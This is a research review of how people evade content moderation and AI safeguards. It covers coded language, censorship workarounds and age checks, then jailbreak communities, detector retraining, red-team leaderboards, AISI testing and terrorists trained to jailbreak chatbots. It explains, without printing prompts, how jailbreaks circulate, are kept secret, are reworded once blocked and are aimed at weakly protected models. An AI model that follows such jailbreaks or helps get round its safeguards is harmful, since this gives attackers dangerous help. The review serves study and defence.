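*Alt‐health influencers and the threat of social media deplatforming* (2024) finds that the threat of removal reduces harmful health content on the platform, but that influencers also use the threat to build a following and send people to fringe sites, where they post more extreme material. The Conversation's *How are social media platforms managing vaccine misinformation* mentions a campaigner whose Telegram following rose from 10,000 to about 74,000 after he complained that Facebook had destroyed his voice. He may have lost a larger audience on Facebook, so these figures don't show whether his growth on Telegram cancelled the benefit of moderation.

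### Coded words for lawful speech

Many people who use coded words aren't trying to break a platform's rules. Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023), in *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, interviewed 19 TikTok creators. The creators tried to predict how the algorithm would interpret their videos, and changed words to avoid what they considered unjustified restrictions while keeping the videos easy for their audience to find. They complained that moderation ignored context, seemed random and was biased against marginalised groups. Because TikTok didn't explain its decisions, the interviews can't establish how often the creators were right about why a video had done badly.

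The free-expression objection to treating evasion information as harmful starts from cases where moderation blocks legitimate content. For example, a sex educator who respells an anatomical term gets a video past a filter that should have allowed it. Nobody loses protection, because blocking the video protected nobody. Advice on respelling corrects the platform's mistake faster than an appeal would, and the people who rely on it are often those with the least influence over the platform's rules.

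This objection is strong when a filter makes many mistakes. If 800 of every 1,000 posts that a filter blocks are harmless, a glossary that lets all of them through restores those 800 but also releases 200 harmful ones. That might well be better if the 200 are crude jokes, but not if they encourage suicide. The objection is much weaker for a filter that blocks 50 harmless posts and 950 harmful ones, and an appeals process would restore the 50 without releasing the 950.

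Relying on coded words causes problems for lawful speakers. A teenager who searches for the correct medical word may not find the educator's video, and odd spellings may make the educator look less trustworthy. If the platform adds the coded word to its list, the educator has to find another one. Harmful users can also hide among lawful ones who use the same words, so moderators can rely less on those words to identify harm. A filter that judged whole messages instead of single words could solve much of this, and large language models seem well suited to the task.

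### How well language models recognise coded wording

Fillies and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation that GPT-4o recognised as false. They then disguised the words that mattered most to its decision in seven ways, each at five strengths, which gave 700 sentences. The models had to classify each sentence as misinformation or not and, in a separate task, recover the original words.

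Simple respelling did little to evade detection. GPT-4o-mini still flagged over 80% of sentences when about half their words had odd spellings. These models were trained on so many misspellings and common substitutions that they recognize the intended words, so respelling loses most of the advantage it had against a list of banned words.

Replacing words with unrelated code words worked better. GPT-4o-mini missed 80% of the misinformation when sentences contained four code words. But the code words also made the sentences hard to understand. After a single replacement, the model could recover the original word only about 40% of the time. The researchers estimated that half of the sentences escaped detection at 2.7 code words (the paper also gives this figure as 3.7), while the model's understanding fell below half at 0.85. A reader who didn't know the code would therefore lose the meaning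 with far fewer code words than it takes to evade the filter.

Community members who have the glossary don't face that problem. Sharing information probably matters little for respelling, which anyone can read and the models usually catch. It probably matters much more for code words, which are useless until people explain them. Those explanations could also help the moderator, for example if the platform gave the model a list of current code words, though Fillies and colleagues didn't test this.

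Their experiment has large gaps. It had no human participants, and it measured "understanding" only by whether a model could reconstruct particular words. A person may well understand a paraphrase without guessing the exact original. All the test sentences were false, so a model that called everything misinformation would have scored perfectly, and the experiment could not measure false positives.

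Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, collected 7,744 Chinese-language reviews from Google Maps, 900 of which used coded language, often to hide a complaint inside apparent praise. Models had to decide which reviews were coded. *Recall* is the share of coded reviews that a model found, and *precision* is the share of its flags that were correct.

| Model | Recall | Precision |
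|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 67% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43% | 80% |

These figures look respectable for the larger models, but coded reviews are much rarer in practice than in this collection. Wan and colleagues read 5,391 restaurant reviews and found only 19 coded ones, or 0.35%. If the researchers tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on the whole collection and it made errors at the same rate elsewhere, then in 10,000 ordinary reviews it would find about 28 of the 35 coded ones and wrongly flag about 310 others, so only one flag in twelve would be correct. The true figure might be better, because the researchers chose some of the reviews in the collection for containing suspicious words. Still, a platform could hardly delete posts automatically on this basis.

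The reviews contained complaints about restaurants, not harmful content, and a platform looking for threats or abuse would have other clues besides the coding. *Lost in Pronunciation* (2025), a study of disguised offensive language in Chinese, cites research that language models do well on explicit violations but struggle with sound-alike words and emoji. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about subtle hate speech and implicit bias, and recommends that humans keep the main role. AI companies have since released more capable models than any in the table, so the best models would probably score higher now. Platforms that check billions of posts may still use small, cheap models for most of them.

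### A way past censorship that students left unused

A community can weaken a barrier only if people want what is behind it. In an 18-month experiment with university students in Beijing, Chen and Yang (2019, *The Impact of Media Censorship*) gave some of the students free access to a tool that gets past China's internet censorship. Nearly half of those students didn't use it at all, and almost none of the others used it to read blocked foreign news.

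Chen and Yang also temporarily paid some students for correct answers to quizzes about news that they could find on a blocked foreign site. These students started reading such news and continued after the payments stopped. Reading it changed what they knew, their political attitudes and what they said they intended to do, while access alone had no such effect.

Lack of access was therefore not the main reason most of these students didn't read foreign news. They may not have known what it offered, or may have expected it to be dull or unreliable, and the quizzes gave them a reason to find out. Students who read the news passed a little of it on to their roommates. Chen and Yang concluded that Chinese censorship could survive even if many more people had a way around it.

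Counting the people who have seen a workaround can therefore greatly overstate the damage. But people who join a community to get past a filter already want something specific, so they resemble the encouraged students more than the others. The experiment also suggests that a community does more damage by making people want the content than by only explaining how to reach it.

A barrier can be effective without being justified. China's censors and a platform that blocks encouragement of self-harm can lose control in the same way, but it would be odd to regret both losses equally, since getting past the censors let the Beijing students read a newspaper.

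### Age checks and rules against promoting workarounds

Since July 25, 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required services that allow pornography to check that users in the UK are adults. One way around the checks is a *virtual private network* (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, reported in *Online Nation* (2025) that daily use of VPN apps rose from about 650,000 people before the checks to a peak of over 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to around 900,000 in November.

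About two-thirds of the increase had therefore disappeared within three months of the peak. Some people may have tried a VPN once out of curiosity, or found sites that didn't check ages. The figures also don't show how many of the new users were children. Adults who use a VPN to avoid showing a pornography site their face or passport don't weaken a law meant to protect children, but they make it harder to measure how well the law works.

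Ofcom says that services subject to the checks should not host or permit content that encourages children to get around them. This puts the duty on the platform rather than the person who posts. VPNs remain legal, and people use them to protect their privacy or connect to an employer's network. A rule against promoting workarounds to children therefore has to allow articles that explain what a VPN is, and criticism of the law that mentions how easily people avoid it. A cautious platform might delete all of these, so the free-expression objection applies here too.

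Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. Platforms can face large fines, but children and parents face no penalty. In January 2026 the Australian government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. The figure shows a large immediate effect, but it doesn't measure how many children then opened a new account with a false age or borrowed someone else's. It also isn't the number of children affected, since one child can have accounts on several platforms.

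Researchers would learn more from surveying the same children about their use before and after such a law than from counting VPN users or closed accounts, provided the children answer honestly. Researchers could also ask where the children learned the workaround. If most heard about it from friends at school, stopping platforms from promoting it would change little.

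## Records of jailbreaks that circulate online

People who share jailbreaks usually post the whole text, so researchers can collect the posts, date them and test whether they work. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Do Anything Now* for December 2022 to December 2023, the first year after ChatGPT's release. The models they tested are long out of date, but their collection is still useful as a history of how jailbreaks spread.

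The study covered 15,140 prompts, of which users had labelled 1,405 as jailbreaks. The prompts came from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord chat servers, three websites for sharing prompts and two existing datasets. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, which suggests most posters were amateurs. But 28 accounts kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The most active account shared 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models.

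Many of the prompts were variants of each other. To group them, Shen and colleagues counted the single-character changes needed to turn one prompt into another and converted the count into a similarity score. On the usual scale, two prompts of 1,000 characters that differ by 300 changes score 0.7. They linked every pair that scored above 0.5 and used an algorithm to find clusters of closely linked prompts.

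This produced 131 families of jailbreaks. About nine in ten had fewer than nine prompts, and on average two accounts shared each of these smaller families over 42 days. The larger families averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people spread the jailbreaks that work and drop the rest. There are probably fewer distinct methods than families, since two prompts that use the same trick in different words would end up in different families.

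### From Discord and Reddit to public websites

Jailbreaks generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites last, on average 23 days later. Those that started on Discord took longer to spread. One family took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues found in the Discord comments that the posters had explicitly asked others not to share the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection.

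These posters evidently thought that publicity would get a jailbreak fixed sooner by drawing the developer's attention to it. Someone who reposts it publicly may get thanks or votes, but everyone who uses it risks losing it. This may be why the posters had to ask for restraint.

Secrecy may not have helped the posters much. This family of jailbreaks first appeared in April 2023 and reached the websites in July. Between those dates, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-3.5 that was almost as vulnerable to widely published jailbreaks as the March version. The request for secrecy is therefore good evidence of what the posters believed, but publicity seems to have done very little to make other jailbreaks less effective in those months.

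The 23-day average also leaves out every jailbreak that never reached a website. The researchers couldn't have recorded a delay for a prompt that stayed on one server, or for one that started on Discord in late 2023 and leaked the following spring. The true delay for jailbreaks that start in private is probably longer. The Discord servers in the study also weren't very private. Shen and colleagues found them by looking through the 20 largest servers that matched "ChatGPT" in a public directory, so they would have missed a small group of friends or criminals.

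From September 2023, more than three-quarters of new jailbreaks in the collection appeared on websites. Two of the newest large families appeared only on FlowGPT, a site where users could offer a jailbreak and a model together as a kind of service. People increasingly used forums to advertise them. By then, many posters apparently saw more benefit in attracting users than in hiding from developers.

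### How long the jailbreaks worked

Shen and colleagues tested five jailbreaks from each of the 11 largest families on 390 questions that OpenAI's policy barred its models from answering. They asked each question five times with each jailbreak. They also tested 129 jailbreaks from the smaller families. The table shows how often three versions of GPT-3.5 answered.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Large families, average | Large families, best jailbreak | Small families, average |
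|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% |

The model answered many of the questions without a jailbreak because they asked for things like legal opinions or political campaign messages. The jailbreaks made much more difference to questions about illegal activity, raising the share that the March version answered from 5.3% to 51.7%.

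Five of the jailbreaks worked at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days. The researchers tested saved versions of the models, so it may not have worked on ChatGPT for all of that time. But the similar results for March and June suggest that for several months OpenAI did little to stop jailbreaks that anyone could find.

The November version blocked most of them at once. When Shen and colleagues added some of the blocked jailbreaks to harmless questions, such as "What is one plus one?", the model still refused to answer. It was apparently reacting to the jailbreak rather than the question, which would explain why a forbidden question was now less likely to get an answer with a jailbreak than without one. Small changes of wording restored some of the jailbreaks' effect, raising the average success rate from 10.3% to as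 much as 38.8%. People can therefore still use a jailbreak that has stopped working as a starting point.

These results offer some support for the Discord posters' belief in secrecy. Jailbreaks from small families worked slightly less often than those from large ones in March, but slightly more often in November. Three jailbreaks from small families still worked more than 80% of the time, and two of those came from Discord. OpenAI may have blocked the best-known jailbreaks and missed some lesser-known ones, although three prompts are too few to show much.

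### Training a detector on old jailbreaks

A developer can also collect the jailbreaks that people post and train a classifier to recognise them. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) examined how quickly such a detector goes out of date. The researchers assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, all dated between February and December 2023.

Piet and colleagues simulated 3,000 of the jailbreak samples in their dataset, although they describe it as real user interactions. These samples came from JailbreakChat, a public website where users voted on which jailbreaks worked. The researchers recovered the vote counts from 188 archived copies of the site and used them to estimate which of 76 jailbreaks people would have chosen each day. They assumed that half of the choices came from novices, who pick a jailbreak in proportion to its total votes, and half from experienced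 users, who pick in proportion to how fast it is gaining votes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three jailbreaks have 600, 300 and 100 votes and gain 0, 10 and 40 votes a day. Novices would choose them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and experienced users 0%, 20% and 80% of the time. The simulated sample would then contain 30% of the first, 25% of the second and 45% of the third. The newest jailbreak would be the most common even though it has the fewest votes.

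The researchers trained a detector on the first month of data and set it to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless requests. At first it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, but nine months later it missed 5.5%. Over the whole test period it caught 95.8% of jailbreaks, and retraining it weekly raised this to 99.7%.

Retraining worked just as well when the detector labelled the new prompts itself as when it learned from the correct labels. Jailbreaks changed slowly enough that each week's detector could recognise nearly all of the following week's jailbreaks, which then became training examples for the next version. However, when the researchers began with one week of labelled data instead of a month, the detector couldn't reach the 0.1% false-positive rate. At 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining but only 95.6% with monthly retraining, which was hardly better than not retraining.

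The importance of these error rates depends on how common jailbreaks are. Piet and colleagues took their harmless requests from people's conversations with a publicly available chatbot. Among about 19,700 requests, they found 54 jailbreaks, or one in 365. At that rate, 100,000 requests would include about 274 jailbreaks. By the last month, the unretrained detector would miss about 15 of them and the retrained one about one. Each would also wrongly flag about 100 harmless requests. Jailbreaks may have been more common, since the researchers looked for them only among requests whose answers an automated filter had flagged.

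Shen and colleagues report that JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023. If so, much of the later change in the simulated data came from old jailbreaks gaining or losing popularity, not from new ones. This would make the detector's task easier than in a year when people kept inventing new methods.

Retraining helped little against methods that were completely new to the detector. Piet and colleagues tested two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak, and the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of those that produced harmful answers. A slower check caught 51% and 79%. It takes a request that has already produced a harmful answer, separates the suspected jailbreak from the question, and tries it on ten other harmful questions. If the jailbreak also gets harmful answers to several of those, it is probably universal. The check can find a jailbreak that nobody has posted, but only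 after someone has used it successfully.

The experiment also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or try to evade it. If a community shared which wordings the detector blocked, its jailbreaks could change faster than the ones in this dataset did.

### Curiosity, testing and misuse

People may post a jailbreak for fun, to show that a safeguard is weak, or to help someone cause harm, and the text is often the same in each case. Piet and colleagues found this when they reviewed 2,674 entries from Shen and colleagues' collection. (The original study counted 1,405 jailbreaks, apparently because it didn't count copies from different places and dates separately.) Piet and colleagues excluded 1,036 entries, all from FlowGPT, as long role-play stories meant to produce explicit content. Only 938 entries were universal jailbreaks, and 866 of those had no harmful request attached.

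Nearly two in five entries were attempts to get explicit stories, and most of the universal jailbreaks didn't indicate what the poster wanted to ask. Votes on JailbreakChat suggest that someone tried the jailbreak and got an answer, but that person could have asked for a rude joke or for help with a crime.

Conversation logs are better evidence because they contain the request. A reader can tell from a log that someone asked a chatbot for malware, for example, but not whether he meant to use it or was only testing the model. Professional researchers also have to ask harmful questions to find out whether a model's safeguards work.

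No one can estimate the number of harmful acts from the number of posts, either. One Reddit forum that Shen and colleagues studied, which was devoted to jailbreaks, had 13,500 members, but the jailbreaks they collected there came from only 183 accounts. Anywhere from zero to thousands of people may have used a given post. Public collections also miss whole channels. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, say that many people who find jailbreaks now publish them on X, which was barely represented in the 2023 collection.

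### What developers report about malicious users

AI companies can see what an account does over weeks, so they can identify misuse much better than someone reading a forum. Anthropic (2025) wrote that cybercriminals and other malicious actors continually try to get around its safeguards. Google describes an attacker who got help from its model Gemini by giving a false reason for the request, and who kept using the same pretext for several weeks to work on phishing and breaking into systems. Google then disabled the attacker's assets and used what it had learned to strengthen its classifiers and the model.

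This is fairly clear evidence that someone with harmful aims reused a method that worked, but not that he got the method from anyone else. Google thought the attacker had learned from his own earlier success.

Criminals also sell the use of jailbreaks without revealing them. In a February 2026 report, Google describes underground services such as Xanthorox, which claim to run their own AI models but actually use jailbroken commercial ones. Customers don't need to know how the jailbreak works, and the seller has a strong reason to keep it secret. Customers who knew the method could use it without paying, and an AI developer who learned it could put the seller out of business. Public collections would probably miss such a jailbreak even if hundreds of people used it every day.

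Counts of banned accounts don't show how many people used a shared jailbreak. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and sorted 13,873 of their actions using a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The catalogue describes what attackers do to victims' systems, not how they got an AI model to help or where they learned that method.

A jailbreak may not always be necessary. Tech Against Terrorism, a counterterrorism organisation, tested more than two dozen leading models with prompts based on real terrorism cases and found that the models fully refused only 57% of the time, according to The Indian Express' *How terrorist groups are using AI to gain an edge in battle*.

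Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, only one of these operations involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, a case of illicit distillation (using one model's answers to train another). Stronger safeguards might explain this, but Fable 5 came out only in June, so attackers had much less time to misuse it and Anthropic had less time to catch them. Anthropic also can't count operations it didn't notice.

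### Jailbreak training in Boko Haram

The most direct evidence that people with violent aims teach each other jailbreaking comes from Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge University. She conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian terrorist group Boko Haram. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarizes her July 2026 report in detail.

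Former members of one faction described repeated training sessions between 2023 and 2025, led by foreign operatives of the Islamic State network. About 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session. The trainers provided laptops and taught the commanders how to prompt and jailbreak AI models. Members of a rival faction said they had also received AI training, through other jihadist contacts.

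The factions then set up dedicated AI units, which ASIS International says had between five and 20 members each. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools and had to pass questions to a commander or the unit. When a model refused, selected users could try to get around the refusal or ask the outside trainers for help. If a company blocked an account, they moved to another. Several interviewees said the refusals were manageable.

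The former members said the models helped them make more powerful explosives and plan attacks with fewer fighters. Juelich didn't measure how much difference AI made, and she doesn't claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Some of the requests, such as how to jump a trench on a motorcycle, may not have needed a jailbreak. Google disputed the findings, telling reporters that its experts had reviewed the work and found the responses weren't specific or detailed enough to result in misuse.

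The interviewees were also describing older models from memory. The Indian Express reports that most of the methods date from before the end of 2024, while *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) says the group was using AI as recently as mid-2025. Juelich didn't test whether the same methods would work against the latest safeguards.

These accounts are much better evidence of harmful intent than any collection of posts, because the people involved said what they wanted the answers for. They are weaker evidence about public sharing, because the trainers may have copied their jailbreaks from Reddit, bought them or worked them out themselves, and the commanders they taught wouldn't necessarily have known which. If the trainers did use public posts, removing those posts earlier might have made their work harder. Once they had taught a method to 40 commanders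 in a camp, removing the original post would have made little difference. The developer would have had to block the method itself or find the accounts using it.

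## Tests of AI safeguards against publicly known jailbreaks

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI compared how well four AI developers had blocked publicly known jailbreaks (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It combined 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers, into attacks on each developer's flagship model. It found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

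### 1,500 combinations on four models

Timm and colleagues expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks, so they rarely copied a published prompt and instead wrote their own versions based on the same ideas. They also invented a few techniques. The test therefore measures what a skilled tester can do with public ideas rather than what a novice can do by pasting in a prompt from Reddit.

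The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses) put together another 500 from techniques that tend to work.

The test set contained 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half asked for specific technical information with little legitimate use, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half were less technical but plainly harmful.

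Trying every combination on every request and model would have taken more than two million prompts, so the testing was done in stages. Each combination was first tried on eight requests in each area. If it got harmful answers to at least four, it was tried on 24 new requests in that area, where it again had to succeed on half. Combinations that passed both stages were tried on all 72 requests, and those that succeeded on at least 75% counted as universal jailbreaks.

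An AI model scored each answer on whether it complied, whether it was relevant, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer had to pass all three to count as a success. When people checked 600 answers, they agreed with the model's verdict on 89%. The model wrongly counted 2.3% of unsuccessful attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among the expert's 500 | Average cost of finding one at random |
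|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Knowing which techniques tend to work greatly raised the success rate on the weaker models. On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. On Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, none of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks. Jailbreak communities share knowledge of which techniques work when they recommend some methods and drop others.

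The dollar figures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software for building and testing combinations. They are useful for comparing models but don't show what a real attacker would pay. Someone who copies a finished jailbreak from a forum, for example, pays nothing to find it.

### What finding none establishes

If 0.3% of all combinations worked on a model, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. One can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 0.3% work on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But there are 100 million combinations, so almost 300,000 could still work on either model. The expert's 500 failures are better evidence, because those combinations had a much higher chance of working.

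The automated judge's errors could also hide some jailbreaks. If it misses 24% of harmful answers, a jailbreak that works every time would score about 76% on average, barely above the 75% threshold. In biology it missed a third, so a perfect jailbreak would score about 67% and fail. The absence of a universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although the judge may miss fewer of the answers that the best jailbreaks produce, since ten combinations passed in biology on the earlier Grok 4.3.

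The judge's errors probably don't explain the zeros for the two strongest models. People checked 200 answers from Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the same two companies, and found no successful jailbreaks, so the judge had missed none there.

A model with no universal jailbreak may still give some harmful answers. A combination that worked on 60% of requests would not have counted as universal, but it might be enough for someone with one particular request. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used automated attacks with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and counted a success only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. Its most effective family of techniques got harmful answers from Fable 5 on 5.0% of the requests, and from Opus 4.8 on 8.5%.

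Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which cost more to run but can be particularly effective against well-defended models. They tested models only in chat, although an attacker would probably do serious hacking by having a model work through long tasks with software tools.

The test conditions differed slightly across the four models. For example, the researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Pro two weeks before the others and limited it to shorter answers. They also set Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to a lower reasoning effort in the first stage, which generally makes a model easier to jailbreak. These differences seem too small to explain a gap between hundreds and none.

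FAR.AI has an interest in the result. It tests safeguards, wrote the minimum standard it measures the models against, and suggests that governments could require that standard when they buy AI systems. A wide gap between companies makes both the testing and the standard look more necessary. Its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that a $58 attack got harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every area tested, but the technical paper found no universal jailbreak for Grok in biology. FAR.AI has sensibly kept the details of the successful jailbreaks out of the public version, so most readers cannot check the counts. Governments, AI developers and established security researchers can ask for the full version.

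### Turning a circulated jailbreak into a defence

Since people can easily rewrite a blocked prompt, a developer needs to block the method behind it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a few examples are enough to block a method. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that safeguards can be repaired.

The developer collects examples of the jailbreak, perhaps from public posts, private reports or its own monitoring. A language model then writes many variants that use the same method to make different harmful requests. The developer retrains a classifier on these variants and on harmless requests, so that it learns to tell them apart. The developer then measures how many harmless requests the retrained classifier blocks and adjusts its threshold for blocking.

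Peng and colleagues tested this on six jailbreak strategies and three models, including GPT-4o. Training the classifier on variants of one example of each strategy cut the jailbreaks' success rate by 99.6% for the forms it was trained on and by 93.6% for altered forms it wasn't. A jailbreak that had worked half the time would work 0.2% of the time in its original form and 3.2% in an altered one.

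Generating variants accounted for much of the improvement. Averaged over seen and unseen forms, the retrained classifier let through 12% of attacks with no generated variants and about 1.3% with 1,000 attempts at generating them for each strategy. A filter that matched text patterns also did well on the forms it was built from, but much worse on altered ones. Lists of banned words on social media also work less well on altered forms.

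The refusal rate for harmless requests rose only slightly. But the classifier's training data included harmless requests from the same collection that the researchers used to test it, so it might block more harmless requests in ordinary use.

This approach works only if the developer finds out about a jailbreak soon enough. Peng and colleagues note that it suits misuse that requires many exchanges, because the developer then has time to act. If a single answer can cause serious harm, retraining the classifier afterwards is too late. They also warn that attackers who know how the developer retrains its classifier may be able to design jailbreaks to get around it.

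Later work broadly supports these findings, though some jailbreaks are harder to learn to detect than others. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a classifier designed to recognise unfamiliar jailbreaks reached its best performance against simple, fixed-template jailbreaks after two updates. An ordinary classifier needed about four to six for these, and as many as 44 for the hardest jailbreak method. More complex jailbreaks generally took more updates.

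A safeguard has to detect a new threat before it can learn to block it. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter that its developers repeatedly retrained on threats from real traffic. Each round fixed the problem that had prompted it, and the score in one category rose from about 22 to 99 out of 100. The filter also scored between 92 and 97 on three published jailbreak methods that it had never trained on. The researchers report that another safeguard, AdaptiveGuard, never learned to block their new categories of threat because the requests looked ordinary and didn't trigger its detector.

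The category that rose from 22 to 99 was misinformation about territorial sovereignty. Rapid retraining can therefore strengthen political censorship as well as protection against weapons, depending on who runs the filter.

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* found that retraining helped little against completely new methods. The good results in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* suggest that newer filters may generalise better, but they cover only three published methods, a small sample of what attackers could invent.

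OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a test of the company's best automatically discovered universal jailbreak on a set of cybersecurity tasks. Using the jailbreak, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with blocking switched off, 10.0% with the safeguards on, and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them. OpenAI was trying to stop this particular attack, so the 0% result doesn't show how well the new safeguards work against others.

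### How long experts take to find a new jailbreak

GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500 of FAR.AI's combinations, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, repeatedly broke its cyber safeguards. Over several rounds, AISI reported jailbreaks to OpenAI, which tried to fix them. According to OpenAI, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing software to exploit them, and didn't seem to make the model less capable.

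Unlike ordinary attackers, AISI's testers could read the reasoning of the system that checks for harmful content, the exact wording of its rules, and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in. An outsider would presumably need much longer. OpenAI says it had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks by the time the model launched, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. This account of the tests comes from OpenAI, but the company has little reason to exaggerate how often testers broke its product.

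Test results were similar for the previous model, GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it, while AISI took six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem. How well a model resists known techniques is therefore a poor guide to how well it will resist an expert looking for a new one.

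Finding new jailbreaks has become harder. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart and finds that the newer one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for some kinds of malicious request. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher (Davies, 2025), describes an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

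The time it takes to jailbreak a model also depends on what the attacker wants. Davies says one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He attributes the improvements to the effort companies put into safeguards, not to the models becoming more capable. If so, a company shouldn't expect a more capable model to be any safer without further work on its safeguards.

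Seven hours of expert work may deter someone acting alone. But if the expert posts the result and 1,000 people use it, that averages about 25 seconds of work per person. Making jailbreaks time-consuming to find protects much less when people share them, unless the developer can fix the model quickly.

### Why repair fails for open-weight models

Users of an open-weight model can keep an old copy that the developer can't update. They can also leave out any separate classifier, because they control the computer that runs the model. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

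Retraining a classifier can still help a company that offers an open-weight model through its own website, because users there have to go through the company's filter. But it doesn't stop anyone from running the model elsewhere.

Developers could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that a jailbroken model has less to reveal. AISI tested this in October 2026 on open-weight models that work with proteins. It found the filtering effective and selective, but the filtering might not withstand *fine-tuning* (training a finished model further on new examples), so someone with the right data may be able to restore the missing knowledge.

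These weaknesses matter more as open-weight models catch up with closed ones. AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the gap stays at 4 to 7 months, safeguards can keep a new closed model's cyber abilities from the public for about that long. A jailbreak that circulates in the first week could remove nearly all of this protection, while one that circulates a year later would remove very little. But by then the company will probably have released a more capable model, whose safeguards will have new abilities to withhold.

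Timm and colleagues unintentionally showed how easily people can get harmful material from open-weight models. They used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to write many of their harmful requests and the sample answers behind their scoring lists. Much of what they tried to extract from the four closed models had therefore already come from a model that anyone can download. But they didn't check whether answers were accurate enough to cause real harm, and a more capable model might give better ones.

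### How one weak model undermines the others

If one model refuses an attacker's request, the attacker can try another model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the safety of the whole field therefore depends greatly on the model with the weakest safeguards.

Suppose 100 people want help with a harmful task and a well-protected model refuses them all. If 60 of them move to a weaker model that helps everyone, the strong safeguards stop 40 people. If word spreads about which model is weak and 90 people move to it, the strong safeguards stop only 10, a drop of three-quarters, even though nobody has found a way past them.

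A jailbreak of the strong model can also do less damage when people can already get the same help elsewhere. If 90 out of 100 people can, a published jailbreak can give that help to at most 10 more. Anthropic made a similar argument about the vulnerabilities that other models could also find.

A leaderboard that names the weakest models is also evasion information, because attackers can use it to choose targets. FAR.AI reduced this risk by withholding the working jailbreaks and sending the developers an unredacted report before publication. The ranking may do more good than harm if it leads the lower-ranked companies to improve their safeguards, since some attackers would soon find out which models are easy to jailbreak anyway. If those companies do nothing, the main effect may be to save attackers some time.

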